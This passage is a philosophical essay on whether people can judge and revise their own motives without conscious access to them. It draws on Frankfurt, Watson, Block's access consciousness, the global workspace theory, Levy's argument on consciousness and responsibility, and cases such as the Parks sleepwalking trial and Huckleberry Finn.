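# Unconscious deliberation and goal pursuit: what they show about reflective agency

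## Reflective agency and access to one's motives

Reflective agency is the capacity to assess one's own motives and to keep, change or drop them on that basis. A motive here is any desire, goal or value that moves someone to act. For example, an employee who stays at the office until nine most evenings notices that she does it to be admired. She decides that this is a poor reason for giving up her evenings, and she stops.

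Psychologists have reported for decades that a good deal of choosing, goal pursuit and self-control happens without awareness, and King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, describe an emerging consensus that much of mental life, perhaps most of it, is unconscious. If people can pursue goals without noticing them, perhaps they can also judge and revise goals without noticing them, even though it seems obvious that a person must notice a motive before judging it. Philosophers have built arguments on the psychologists' experiments, but many of those experiments have since failed to replicate. Whether judging a motive requires noticing it also matters for AI systems, because much of their reasoning never appears in anything they report.

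### Judging a motive versus wanting something else more

The classic account of this capacity comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 used a hierarchy of desires to explain what sets persons apart from other creatures with desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as stay late or smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what their craving is like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish for that craving to make him take any, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

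Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". He thought that animals and small children are wantons, and that adults are wantons some of the time. A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. Frankfurt's wanton addict may plan cleverly how to get his drug, and he may even feel torn between wanting to take it and wanting to refrain, but he never considers which of these desires he wants to win. The unwilling addict does consider this, and he hates his craving and fights it, but loses. The employee was a wanton about her late evenings until the day she noticed, however well she organised them.

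Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires does not by itself settle whether a person must be aware of a desire in order to take a stand on it. He allowed that people can want things without knowing it, including wanting to have certain desires. He also thought that some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without any forethought. Yet he tied second-order volitions to reason, because he thought reason is what lets a person become critically aware of her own will.

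Frankfurt's account has another gap, because a second-order volition is still a desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that adding more desires to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". If the employee wants to be admired and also wants not to be moved by that want, it is unclear why the second desire should have any special authority. She might not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment to one desire settles the matter, but Watson found this arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to an agent's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. That may answer Watson, but it doesn't require the agent to assess her motives, since she can feel no restlessness about a motive she has never examined.

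Watson proposed separating desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. On Watson's account, a person values roughly what she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. Using evaluative language does not always show that a person values something in this sense. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it after she has stopped seeing any reason against her own divorce.

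This gives a usable way to distinguish evaluation from a stronger rival desire. Suppose that a colleague of the employee also stops staying late, but only because he is exhausted and now wants sleep more than admiration. Their behaviour looks the same. After a fortnight's holiday he is rested and starts staying late again. A holiday does not have this effect on her, because being rested does not make admiration a better reason for staying late. She may also become less keen to volunteer for showy projects, because she judged the motive itself and it was also a motive for volunteering. The test is imperfect, since habits outlast judgments and people relapse, but it suggests that experiments should look for a change that appears wherever the reason applies and outlasts the rival desire.

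Watson also argues that people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth taking, and only rarely ask which of their desires they should act on. The employee could have asked whether the late evenings were worth it, concluded that they were not, and gone home without thinking about admiration at all. That would have been a sensible decision based on her values, but not an exercise of reflective agency as defined above, which requires judging the motive itself.

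### Access and the global workspace

"Being aware of a motive" is vague, and the standard way to make it more precise comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that people use the word "consciousness" for several different things without distinguishing them. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. There is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, such as feeling pain or hearing a drill. A content is access-conscious when it is poised to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally.

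Block illustrated how a person might experience something without being able to use it in thought or action. Someone is deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside the window, and at noon she suddenly realises that the drill has been running for some time. On Block's reading, she was hearing it all along, but the noise became available for her to think about, complain about or act on only at noon. He also imagined the reverse, a patient with a blind area in his visual field who finds himself knowing what is there without any visual experience of it. Block doubted that any such patient exists.

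What follows concerns only access. Whether wanting admiration felt like anything makes no difference to whether the employee could weigh that want against her other reasons. King and Carruthers argue similarly about blame, where a person's excuse is that she did not know what she was doing, and how her experience felt hardly matters. Block's notion also suits motives well, because he counts thoughts, beliefs and desires as the paradigm cases of access-conscious states. Access can also change over time, and Block compares it to his car, which is accessible to him now but will not be later, when his wife has it. The employee may see clearly on Sunday why she stays late but not have that thought available at eight on Tuesday evening.

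Global access means that a mental content is available to many systems at once, including those for reasoning, planning, memory and speech. It is the usual account of how a brain achieves what Block described, and the leading theory of it is the global workspace model, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. In this model, the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel, such as one that recognises faces and another that tracks positions in space. Most of what they compute stays local. At any moment, one coalition of processors gets its output into a workspace of very limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. King and Carruthers say the broadcast reaches the systems for planning, decision-making and verbal report, those that form long-term memories, and those that produce full-blown emotional reactions.

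Beginning in 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this psychological sketch into a hypothesis about neurons, which *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews. The workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many brain areas and especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. A stimulus first activates the sensory areas whether or not the person ends up seeing it. If the signal is strong enough and attention selects it, feedback from higher areas amplifies it until the network's activity suddenly becomes self-sustaining, which the theory calls ignition. Neurons coding for that content fire together and inhibit the rest. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, recorded brain activity begins to differ between trials on which people see it and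 trials on which they miss it.

The lecture slides *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (Dehaene, 2026) give the example of a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on. The car's electronics registered the low tank before she did. Part of the difference between her and the car is that she can use the information for almost any purpose. She can work out whether the tank will last to the next town, change her route, mention it to a passenger or remember it tomorrow. In the car, one circuit carries the information and the others run without it.

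Dehaene distinguishes this global availability from self-monitoring, in which a system represents its own states, for instance that it knows something or has made a mistake. The driver's thought about fuel needs only global availability, but the employee's thought, "I am doing this to be admired", also needs self-monitoring because it is about herself. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) describe a further kind of consciousness that builds on access, the capacity to think of features of oneself as one's own. So we should not expect access alone to be enough for reflective agency, but whether it is necessary is disputed.

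Dehaene's scheme also includes contents that are strong enough to enter the workspace and stay out of it only because attention is elsewhere. He calls them preconscious. The employee's motive may well have been preconscious for years, so that one honest question would have made it obvious. Such a motive differs a good deal from one that no amount of attention would reveal, and we cannot tell the two apart from experiments that show only that people *did not* notice a motive.

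*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested the neuronal version of the model against a major rival, using pass and fail criteria that supporters of both theories had agreed in advance. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the test covered 256 participants and neither theory's central prediction survived intact. The workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal ignition when a stimulus disappears. The team did not find one, although the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. This is a real problem for a claim about where and when conscious access happens in the brain. It does less damage to the underlying functional idea that some contents are available to nearly every system while others are confined to one, and a claim about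 evaluating motives needs only that idea.

### Access and accurate report

In practice, researchers find out what people have access to by asking them, so the common test of global access is reportability, meaning that the system can state the content accurately. Access does not require reportability, however. Block gives rational control of speech the least weight among his marks of access because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he grants that it is often the best practical guide. Mashour and colleagues likewise hold that access can occur with or without an overt report.

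A person can also answer accurately about something without having access to it. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well above chance about what is there, a condition known as blindsight. If an experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind area and asks whether it was vertical or horizontal, the patient may correctly guess "vertical." By Block's standard, he still has no access to the line, because he could not have volunteered its direction or used it as a premise in reasoning until he heard his own guess and believed it.

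The same trouble arises with everyday motives. Before she noticed anything, the employee might have sincerely told a friend that she stayed late because the project needed her. She would have been fluently reporting a motive that was not the one moving her. Or the friend might have told her that she was showing off, and she might have come to believe it. She could then use the fact that she wants admiration in her reasoning, although she learned it the way one learns something about a stranger. This seems good enough for judging a motive. She needs the information that the motive is at work in her, and it should not matter much whether she got it by looking inward or from someone who knows her well.

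### Two strengths of the requirement

The access requirement is the claim that an agent can evaluate and revise a motive only if that motive is globally accessible to her. People who assert it may mean one of two things.

The constitutive version is the claim that nothing, in humans or any other system, could count as evaluating a motive without access to it. The causal version is the weaker claim that human brains, as a matter of fact, cannot evaluate a motive without such access. The constitutive version implies the causal one, but not vice versa. If only the causal version is true, the requirement is a fact about human brains, and a system with a different design might evaluate its motives without global access.

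Arguments and imagined cases bear on the constitutive version. Suppose that a process in the employee's brain compares her wish for admiration with the rest of her values and, because the wish fits poorly with them, weakens it over a few weeks. None of this reaches her planning, speech or memory. A defender of the constitutive version says that she has not evaluated her motive, because the process merely happened in her, as digestion does, and she took no stand. An opponent says that if the process was sensitive to the right reasons, it was her evaluation whether she knew of it or not. Brain scans can't settle this, because the two sides can agree on every detail of what the brain did and still disagree about what makes an evaluation the agent's own. The defender also has to avoid settling the question by definition. If "evaluating" simply means bringing one's whole outlook to bear on something,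 and only global access makes the whole outlook available, then the requirement is true but not very interesting.

The causal version can be tested by experiment, at least in principle. To refute it, researchers would have to show that a motive was at work, that the person had no access to it at the time, and that the motive itself changed, rather than her tactics or energy. They would also have to show that the change came from an assessment of the motive, not from its weakening through fatigue or lack of reward. Showing all of this together would be difficult. The causal version would be supported by cases in which people keep pursuing a goal without access to it but cannot revise it until they gain access. Failures to find unconscious revision would support it only weakly, since the stimuli may just have been too faint to have much effect.

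Some indirect support comes from the kinds of task that seem to require consciousness. Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache argued in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001) that these include holding information in mind for a lasting period, combining mental operations in new ways, and spontaneously generating intentional behaviour. Judging a motive would plausibly require the first two, because a person has to keep the motive in mind while comparing it with values they may never have compared it with before. This is an extrapolation, and it depends on the list being right. The philosopher Neil Levy, the most thorough defender of the view that moral responsibility requires consciousness, also rests part of his case on what he regards as an empirical fact about which information the brain makes available to the person.

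Responsibility is a separate question from reflective agency, though the literature often treats them together. King and Carruthers deny that consciousness is necessary for responsibility, partly because people rightly feel guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday. They may be correct, but someone who forgets a birthday has not evaluated any motive, so the example does not count against the access requirement. Shepherd and Levy suggest that weighing reasons for and against an action may require consciousness. This does not establish the access requirement either, because most of the reasons people weigh concern the world and not their own motives.

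### Five capacities

Claims about "unconscious agency" often rest on the mistaken inference that if people can do one thing without awareness, they can also do something harder without it. Laying out the capacities in order, each with an example of what the employee might do, helps avoid this mistake.

| Capacity | In the employee's case |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Pursuing a goal | She stays late, and the wish for admiration keeps her there. |
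| 2. Adjusting the means | Her manager starts leaving at six, so she sends emails at eleven at night instead. |
| 3. Settling conflicts between goals | An old friend is in town for one evening, and she goes to dinner. |
| 4. Dropping or devaluing a goal | A new manager takes no interest in long hours. Staying late loses its appeal, and she drifts out of it. |
| 5. Assessing a motive as a motive and revising it | She notices that she works late to be admired, judges that a poor reason, and stops. |

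Frankfurt's wanton could manage the first three levels, and there is no obvious reason he could not manage the fourth, since desires fade in both rats and people when acting on them is no longer rewarded. In the original story, the noticing gives access to the motive, and the judgment puts the episode at the fifth level. The stopping alone could belong to the fourth.

That overlap makes experimental results hard to interpret. Laboratory measures usually record behaviour, such as how long someone persists at a task or how much effort she puts in, and a drop in persistence looks the same whether a goal has faded or the person has rejected it. The fifth capacity also has two parts, assessment and change, and an experiment might find one without the other. The unwilling addict, for example, assesses his craving thoroughly but revises nothing. Full reflective agency requires both parts, with the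 change resulting from the assessment.

### Reading the experiments

Most of the evidence compares groups of people, and three statistical ideas come up again and again. The first is effect size, usually written *d*, which expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread of scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who have read words about achievement work on a puzzle for 11 minutes on average, others work for 10, and the standard deviation within each group is 2 minutes. Then *d* is 0.5. If the times follow a bell curve, about 69% of the first group worked longer than the average member of the second. With a *d* of 0.2, the figure would be 58%, a difference that would be hard to detect without a large study. The related measure *g* includes a small correction for studies with few participants.

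A direct replication repeats a study, following the original method as closely as possible, to test whether the same procedure gives the same result. Researchers also run looser replications, with new materials or a new task, but when one of those fails, it is easy to blame the changes.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. It severely distorts the evidence from small studies. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.64 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least three times too large, and so will their average. With 200 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.2, so the exaggeration is much smaller. Many small positive studies can therefore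 be published even when the true effect is close to zero, and one large direct replication may be more informative than all of them together.

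## The argument that evaluating a motive requires global access

Neil Levy gives the most developed argument for the access requirement, although he was writing about blame and praise. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that people are responsible for an action only when they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. He does not think that being conscious of those facts is enough to make anyone responsible. He had argued in an earlier book that luck rules out responsibility altogether, and Lantz Fleming Miller, in *Review of Consciousness & Moral Responsibility by Neil Levy*, reports that Levy compares his project to that of an atheist working out what God would have to be like. Levy thinks consciousness matters because people can do things with globally broadcast information that they can't do with other information. Since this reason isn't specific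 to blame, it applies to motives too.

### The argument in steps

Levy makes his argument about attitudes in general. Applied to motives, it runs like this:

1. To assess a motive is to set it against a wide range of one's other beliefs, values and goals.
2. Only globally broadcast contents can be compared with so wide a range.
3. So nobody assesses a motive that stays outside the global workspace.
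4. A motive expresses the agent only if she has assessed it.
5. So a motive that stays outside the workspace does not express the agent.

Premise 4 comes from Levy's view of what a person is. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* (Timmerman and Clancy 2015) describes him as taking someone's real self to be all of her attitudes together. No single attitude can reflect that whole until she has checked it against the others.

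Premise 2 rests on the global workspace model. Content that stays inside one specialised system can affect behaviour, but its conflicts with the person's other beliefs go undetected. Levy thinks behaviour guided this way is rigid. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, describes Levy's notion of an action script, a well-practised chain of movements in which each one triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A script responds only to the cues that practice has built into it. Levy also applies the idea to a woman who took a sleeping pill, got out of bed, logged on and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day, and remembered none of it. This example strains his account somewhat, since a coherent invitation for a particular evening looks like more than a string of overlearned movements.

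A better illustration of premise 2 is an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen, who asked people to rate a man and a woman for the post of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other had the opposite profile. People rated the man as better qualified whichever profile he had, and they changed their view of what the job required to match. Levy asks us to suppose that one of these people would have rejected his own sexism if he had noticed it. This person was aware of a sensible thought like "a police chief needs to be streetwise", which he checked against his values and found nothing wrong with. He didn't check his preference for a man, because he hadn't noticed it. Levy's argument requires only that this can happen, so it doesn't depend on how well the experiment holds up.

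### Personally available information

Levy's official condition is that the relevant information must be "personally available" to the agent. She must be able to retrieve it easily for use in reasoning, meaning that many ordinary cues would bring it to mind without a leading question. It must also be "online", meaning that it is guiding what she does.

Levy explains the difference between a belief's being online and its being easily retrievable with a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends that evening. While dressing, she picks out a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary, so her belief about the date is online. Yet as King and Carruthers tell the story, she has seen her husband several times that week, looked at the date when planning the dinner and walked past the wedding photographs in the hall, and none of this reminded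 her. The belief is not easily retrievable, and Levy concludes that its influence on her choice of necklace does not make her responsible for forgetting. A belief can also be easy to retrieve but idle. If she were travelling somewhere remote, out of contact with her husband, any ordinary reminder might bring the anniversary to mind, but she might not meet one.

By this standard, the employee's wish to be admired was not personally available before she noticed it. It guided her every evening, and she must have met plenty of cues, such as her pleasure whenever the manager walked past her desk at eight. But none of them made her think of the wish, and she noticed it only when asked a pointed question.

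Levy's condition is close to Block's access consciousness, but Block includes availability to many systems in his definition, while Levy treats it as an empirical question whether personally available information is broadcast widely, and answers that it is. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about human brains, and the argument as he gives it supports only the causal version of the access requirement. To support the constitutive version, he would have to show that no system of any design could compare a motive widely without broadcasting it. That is far from obvious, since a system might keep a compressed record of everything it values in one place and check each motive against it there.

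The claim that only broadcast information is personally available also looks too strong. A commuter driving home turns left at the usual junction while listening to the radio. If a passenger asked where she was going, she would answer at once. Her goal is active and easy to retrieve, but it is probably not being broadcast then. The access requirement can allow for this because it applies only when someone evaluates a motive. The employee had to have her wish for admiration in mind when she judged it, but she doesn't need to think of it every time she goes home at six.

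### From responsibility to motives

Levy requires people to be aware of what makes an action good or bad, not of why they are doing it. In Darley and Batson's Good Samaritan experiment of 1973, students at a Princeton seminary walked across campus to give a talk and passed an actor slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of the students told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. Levy holds the students responsible because they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, even if they had no idea how much the hurry had influenced them.

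Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, thinks that Levy should excuse more people than he does. He suggests that when circumstances influence people without their noticing, they often fail to see that they are being rude or selfish, and assess some invented reason instead. Whether or not Caruso is right about blame, a student who doesn't realise that his wish to be punctual made him walk past the man is in no position to judge that wish. The student can meet Levy's condition without exercising any reflective agency.

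To apply Levy's argument to reflective agency, we have to replace the agent's awareness of the character of her act with awareness of the motive behind it. She must also recognise the motive as her own and as the one behind her act, which requires the self-monitoring that Dehaene distinguishes from access. Finally, her verdict must affect the motive, which the unwilling addict's verdict fails to do.

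The access requirement needs steps 1 to 3 of Levy's argument but not premise 4, because it makes no claim about which motives express the agent. Much of the criticism of Levy is aimed at premise 4. Timmerman and Clancy, for example, imagine an unreflective man who systematically pursues his own interests and ignores everyone else's welfare, without any awareness of the attitudes behind this. They seem right that it would be odd to say the selfishness isn't really his, but he still hasn't assessed it, so he is not a counterexample to the access requirement. King and Carruthers's earlier claim that people are never conscious of their attitudes is a more radical challenge. Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that the evidence for this claim need not worry philosophers.

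### How wide the comparison must be

Levy describes broadcast contents as interacting with the "full range" of a person's attitudes. If assessing a motive literally required this, nobody could do it, because the workspace holds very little at a time. The employee probably based her verdict on a few considerations, such as how she would like to spend her evenings and what she thinks of people who show off. If a few considerations are enough, a small unconscious process with only a few inputs might also be able to assess a motive.

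Levy's best reply is that a comparison can be wide without being long. When the employee thinks "I am doing this to be admired", almost anything she cares about could be relevant, including things she would never have thought to list beforehand. She might remember that her father's boasting used to embarrass her. An unconscious process with fixed inputs would miss that memory unless it was one of those inputs. On this reading, assessing a motive means exposing it to objections from whatever else one believes and values, even if few come up at the time. This version of premise 1 is more defensible. It also makes assessment a matter of degree, since more objections will come to mind on a quiet Sunday than late on a working day.

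Timmerman and Clancy's objection also applies here. If a motive only has to be capable of entering the workspace, many motives outside it seem to qualify. Suppose a man has never noticed his own sexist attitudes. If he cared enough about equality, they suggest, he would have called those attitudes up and changed them. Since he hasn't, perhaps his other attitudes implicitly approve of the sexist ones.

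The police chief experiment suggests why this doesn't follow. A man can care a great deal about equality and still find nothing to correct, because whenever he looks for his reason he finds a respectable one. He doesn't object to his own sexism because he never compares it with his values. Even if Timmerman and Clancy are right about responsibility, being able to assess a motive is different from having assessed it.

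### The relevance network

King and Carruthers dispute premise 2 directly. They argue that the brain compares contents with a person's values before broadcasting those contents, and that this comparison helps determine which ones are broadcast.

King and Carruthers's argument starts with how contents enter the global workspace. A person's current goals direct attention, which boosts some contents above the threshold for broadcasting and suppresses others. A second network competes for control of attention. Researchers usually call it the saliency network, because loud bangs and sudden movements trigger it. King and Carruthers prefer "relevance network", because it also checks unattended sights, sounds and memories against the person's standing values and goals. They use it to explain the cocktail party effect, in which someone absorbed in one conversation seems to hear nothing of the others,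 but notices at once when a person across the room mentions her name. Mind-wandering works in a similar way, as when someone reading a dull article for work finds that she has started planning dinner. Some researchers describe the process as equivalent to a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the present focus of attention against the alternatives.

This gives King and Carruthers a different account of the forgotten anniversary. Perhaps seeing the date activated the woman's belief, but the belief lost the competition for attention because, given her goals and values at the time, arranging the dinner ranked higher. If so, her forgetting reflects an evaluation, and her husband has some reason to feel hurt. They add that one such lapse does not show that she doesn't care about her marriage. It would help her case if she had been overwhelmed at work or if it was only their twelfth anniversary,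 but not if she had been busy with her fantasy football team.

If King and Carruthers are right, premise 2 is false as it stands, because the brain compared the name at the party with the listener's concerns before broadcasting it. But Levy could still claim that only broadcast contents get a *wide* comparison, and the party example does not refute that. A person's own name is so familiar that the brain could pick it out with little more than a stored template. Even so, most listeners in laboratory versions of the party miss their name. A better test would use a remark that matters only because of other things the listener knows. For example, someone behind her might mention that the 11.40 train, which she was planning to catch, isn't running. If remarks like that regularly caught people's attention, the relevance network would have to draw on a good deal of what they know.

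King and Carruthers accept that conscious reflection brings in a wider range of beliefs and values than spontaneous decision does. They describe a hurried interviewer who turns down a black candidate because he "doesn't feel right for the job". With more thought, the interviewer's belief in equality and his anger at injustice might have influenced his decision. King and Carruthers therefore disagree with Levy about breadth less than it first appears, since they think that broadcasting widens the comparison, while Levy thinks that a wide comparison is impossible without it.

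King and Carruthers's hardest example seems to favour Levy. Parents sometimes forget a child in a hot car. Suppose a father's belief that his child was still in the car became active as he took out his keys at the office door, but his attention stayed on the meeting he was late for. King and Carruthers accept the unsettling implication that he may have lacked proper concern for the child under the circumstances. (They add that if no belief about the danger was ever activated, he made no such judgment.) Yet his grief afterwards leaves little doubt that he values his child more than a meeting. If the relevance network did compare the two, it must have drawn on very little of what he values, so it is hard to count the comparison as the father's own assessment.

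The relevance network also doesn't explain how people evaluate their motives, which an account of reflective agency needs to explain. The network uses a person's motives as the standard for selecting what she attends to next, whereas evaluating a motive means applying a standard to the motive itself. Suppose the employee is at her desk at seven when the manager says her name down the corridor, and she looks up. Her wish for admiration helped make the sound relevant, but nothing in the process assessed the wish. If anything, the network served the wish, since the more she wants to be admired, the more readily signs of admiration will catch her attention.

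The case can be made harder, because King and Carruthers say that the network checks memories as well as sights and sounds. Perhaps the thought that she is showing off is weakly activated as she agrees to another late meeting, and it loses out because her slides aren't finished. Her brain has then weighed a thought about her motive against her goals. But the only result is that she doesn't think about it now, and she wants admiration as much as before. King and Carruthers would need a case in which the unconscious weighing changed the motive, and they don't give one. If the thought had won, it would have entered the workspace, where Levy says assessment happens.

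*Beyond Cortical Signatures* gives independent reason to think that the brain can settle competitions between actions without conscious access. It describes how the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do this by releasing one action while inhibiting its rivals. This bears on the third of the five capacities, settling conflicts between goals, but it doesn't support unconscious evaluation, because the winning action may come from a motive that nobody has examined.

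### The sleepwalker

In May 1987 a Canadian named Kenneth Parks fell asleep on his couch, got up, and drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe wounds on his hands only then. He had a history of sleepwalking, was under extreme stress, and had got on very well with his in-laws. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

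Levy explains the acquittal by arguing that Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. Because these facts never reached the workspace, Parks could not weigh them against his values, and his actions expressed none of those values.

King and Carruthers agree that Parks was not responsible, but they attribute this to the state of his brain during sleep rather than to his lack of awareness. Sleepwalking begins in the deepest stages of non-REM sleep. Pathways between the thalamus and the motor part of the cingulate cortex become active, while most of the cortex stays inactive, including the prefrontal areas involved in decisions. The evaluative networks are also inactive, apart from the amygdala, which can still respond to simple threats. On this account, Parks's values were inactive, so even unconscious processes could not have drawn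 on them.

Parks's case does not help decide between these accounts, because sleep took away both broadcasting and evaluation, so both accounts predict that he was not responsible. To separate them, we need someone who is awake and whose evaluative systems are working normally, but who is unaware of one particular fact or motive. The anniversary and police chief cases meet these conditions, and the two sides disagree about responsibility in them, as expected.

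The physiology is also less settled than either account suggests. *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of sleep-related dissociative states, says the mechanism of sleepwalking is not well known, and illustrates regional differences in brain activity with recordings from one epileptic patient. Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, describe sleepwalking and related conditions as wakefulness and sleep occurring at the same time. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* describes whether sleepwalkers are conscious as an open question, and notes that some can keep up a conversation and that reports of dream-like experiences go back to the eighteenth century.

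Suppose Parks was dreaming that he was fighting off intruders. Levy could still excuse him, since he would not have known whom he was attacking. But Parks might then have had access to plenty of information to guide his actions, and his problem would have been that it was false. There is also no sign that he acted on a standing motive he might have evaluated. His case is good evidence that people can do complicated things while their values are inactive, but it is little evidence about whether someone whose values are active can assess a motive without access to it.

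### Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses a scene from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to argue that people can deserve praise for acting on reasons they don't recognise. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, when he meets some men hunting for runaways. He shares the moral views of his time and believes he ought to give Jim up, but he can't bring himself to do it. He is moved by either sympathy or a dim sense that Jim is a person like himself, though he doesn't recognise this as a good reason. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for not giving Jim up, and many readers agree.

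If she is right, premise 4 is in doubt, because a motive that Huck has never endorsed seems to express him better than his considered judgment does. Levy disagrees. He and Shepherd argue that Huck is unaware of what makes his act right and so can't assess it against his own values, which greatly reduces both his control over the act and how far it expresses him. They add that our intuitions about such cases depend on everyday assumptions about what consciousness does, which may be mistaken. That is possible, but accepting it would mean giving up the strong intuition that Huck's kindness to Jim is his own.

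A defender of the access requirement, however, can grant Arpaly all of this. Huck's sympathy won out over his conscience. This settled a conflict between motives, but Huck did not judge that his sympathy was a good motive. Insofar as he judged himself, he thought he had done wrong.

A defender of unconscious evaluation could argue that Huck intelligently revised a motive without reflection, since his feelings about Jim changed for good reasons as he got to know him during the journey. The change was certainly an improvement, and it is a better candidate for such a revision than anything in the party or anniversary example. But Huck was responding to Jim, not to an assessment of his own motives, and reflective agency as defined here requires the latter. Huck's conscious moral beliefs were the worst guide he had, so the case instead casts doubt on the value of reflective agency.

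Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter that would return Jim to his owner. Before sending it, he remembers Jim's many kindnesses on the river and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell for it. This time he is fully conscious of the considerations in Jim's favor. They change what he does, but he still believes it is wicked and doesn't take the chance that global access gives him to reassess his conscience.

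### What the 2025 test means for the argument

Of Levy's premises, only premise 2 depends on the global workspace theory. If the theory is wrong, assessing a motive might still require a wide comparison, but we would lose the main reason for thinking that the comparison requires broadcasting. Miller doubts that the theory is strong enough to support the premise. He asks how signals as different as sights and memories could be integrated unless something translated them into a common code, and what would then be left for a central mechanism to do. Levy, however, allows that the information may stay spread across many brain systems, as long as these work together to produce integrated behaviour.

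The adversarial test that Ferrante and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 is a more serious problem. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI, with magnetic sensors outside the head, and with electrodes implanted in epileptic patients. Teams with no stake in either theory ran the study. The workspace theory made three main predictions, and the results were mixed:

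| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The prefrontal cortex carries information about what people see | Partly confirmed. Implanted prefrontal electrodes distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy (chance was 50%), but not which way a face was turned. |
| Prefrontal activity ignites when a picture appears and again when it disappears | The response to pictures appearing was strong. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the full predicted pattern. |
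| The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with the areas that process the picture | The measure agreed in advance gave no support. A second, exploratory measure did find such links. |

In their response, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, supporters of the theory emphasise that ignition did follow a picture's appearance within the predicted time, however long the picture stayed on the screen. That is true, but the missing second ignition is hard to attribute to poor equipment, since the same methods detected responses in other parts of the brain when pictures disappeared.

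Premise 2 needs only the functional idea of broadcasting, which Ferrante and colleagues did not test directly, so the missing ignition does little to weaken it. The missing information about which way faces were turned is a bigger problem. Participants could see this, and presumably they could have mentioned it or reasoned about it if asked. Yet the prefrontal cortex, where the theory places much of the broadcasting, showed almost no sign of it. The magnetic sensors picked up only a faint trace, which may have come from areas further back.

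Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what people experience, such as abstract categories, and that the brain might retrieve the details when needed. If so, information can be easy to retrieve without being broadcast, as with the commuter's goal of getting home. That would count against Levy's claim that ease of retrieval and broadcast always go together. It would be a weaker objection to the access requirement, because a person could still bring a motive to mind and weigh it against her other values when judging it.

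*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. But for the argument about motives, the larger gap is in the stimuli researchers have used. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* includes an audit of how many experiments relevant to theories of consciousness used content with positive or negative value for the participant. None in its main sample did, and the most generous count was 6 out of 57. The evidence that broadcasting makes wide comparison possible therefore comes almost entirely from stimuli such as faces and letters, and applying it to wishes and values is still an extrapolation.

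## What makes a process automatic, and how unawareness is measured

Psychologists who report that people choose, pursue goals or control themselves without conscious guidance usually call the process "automatic" or "nonconscious". Researchers use these words both for motives to which the person has no access and for things people do easily, or even against their will, while knowing exactly what they are doing. Before an experiment can count for or against the access requirement, we need to know what its participants were unaware of and how the researchers found that out. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) concluded that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. The journal printed their review with other researchers' replies, some of them hostile.

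### Four features that come apart

*The four horsemen of automaticity*, by the social psychologist John Bargh (1994), lists the four features usually used to define automaticity: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. A process can be automatic because the person is unaware of it, did not mean to start it, needs almost no attention for it, or cannot easily stop it.

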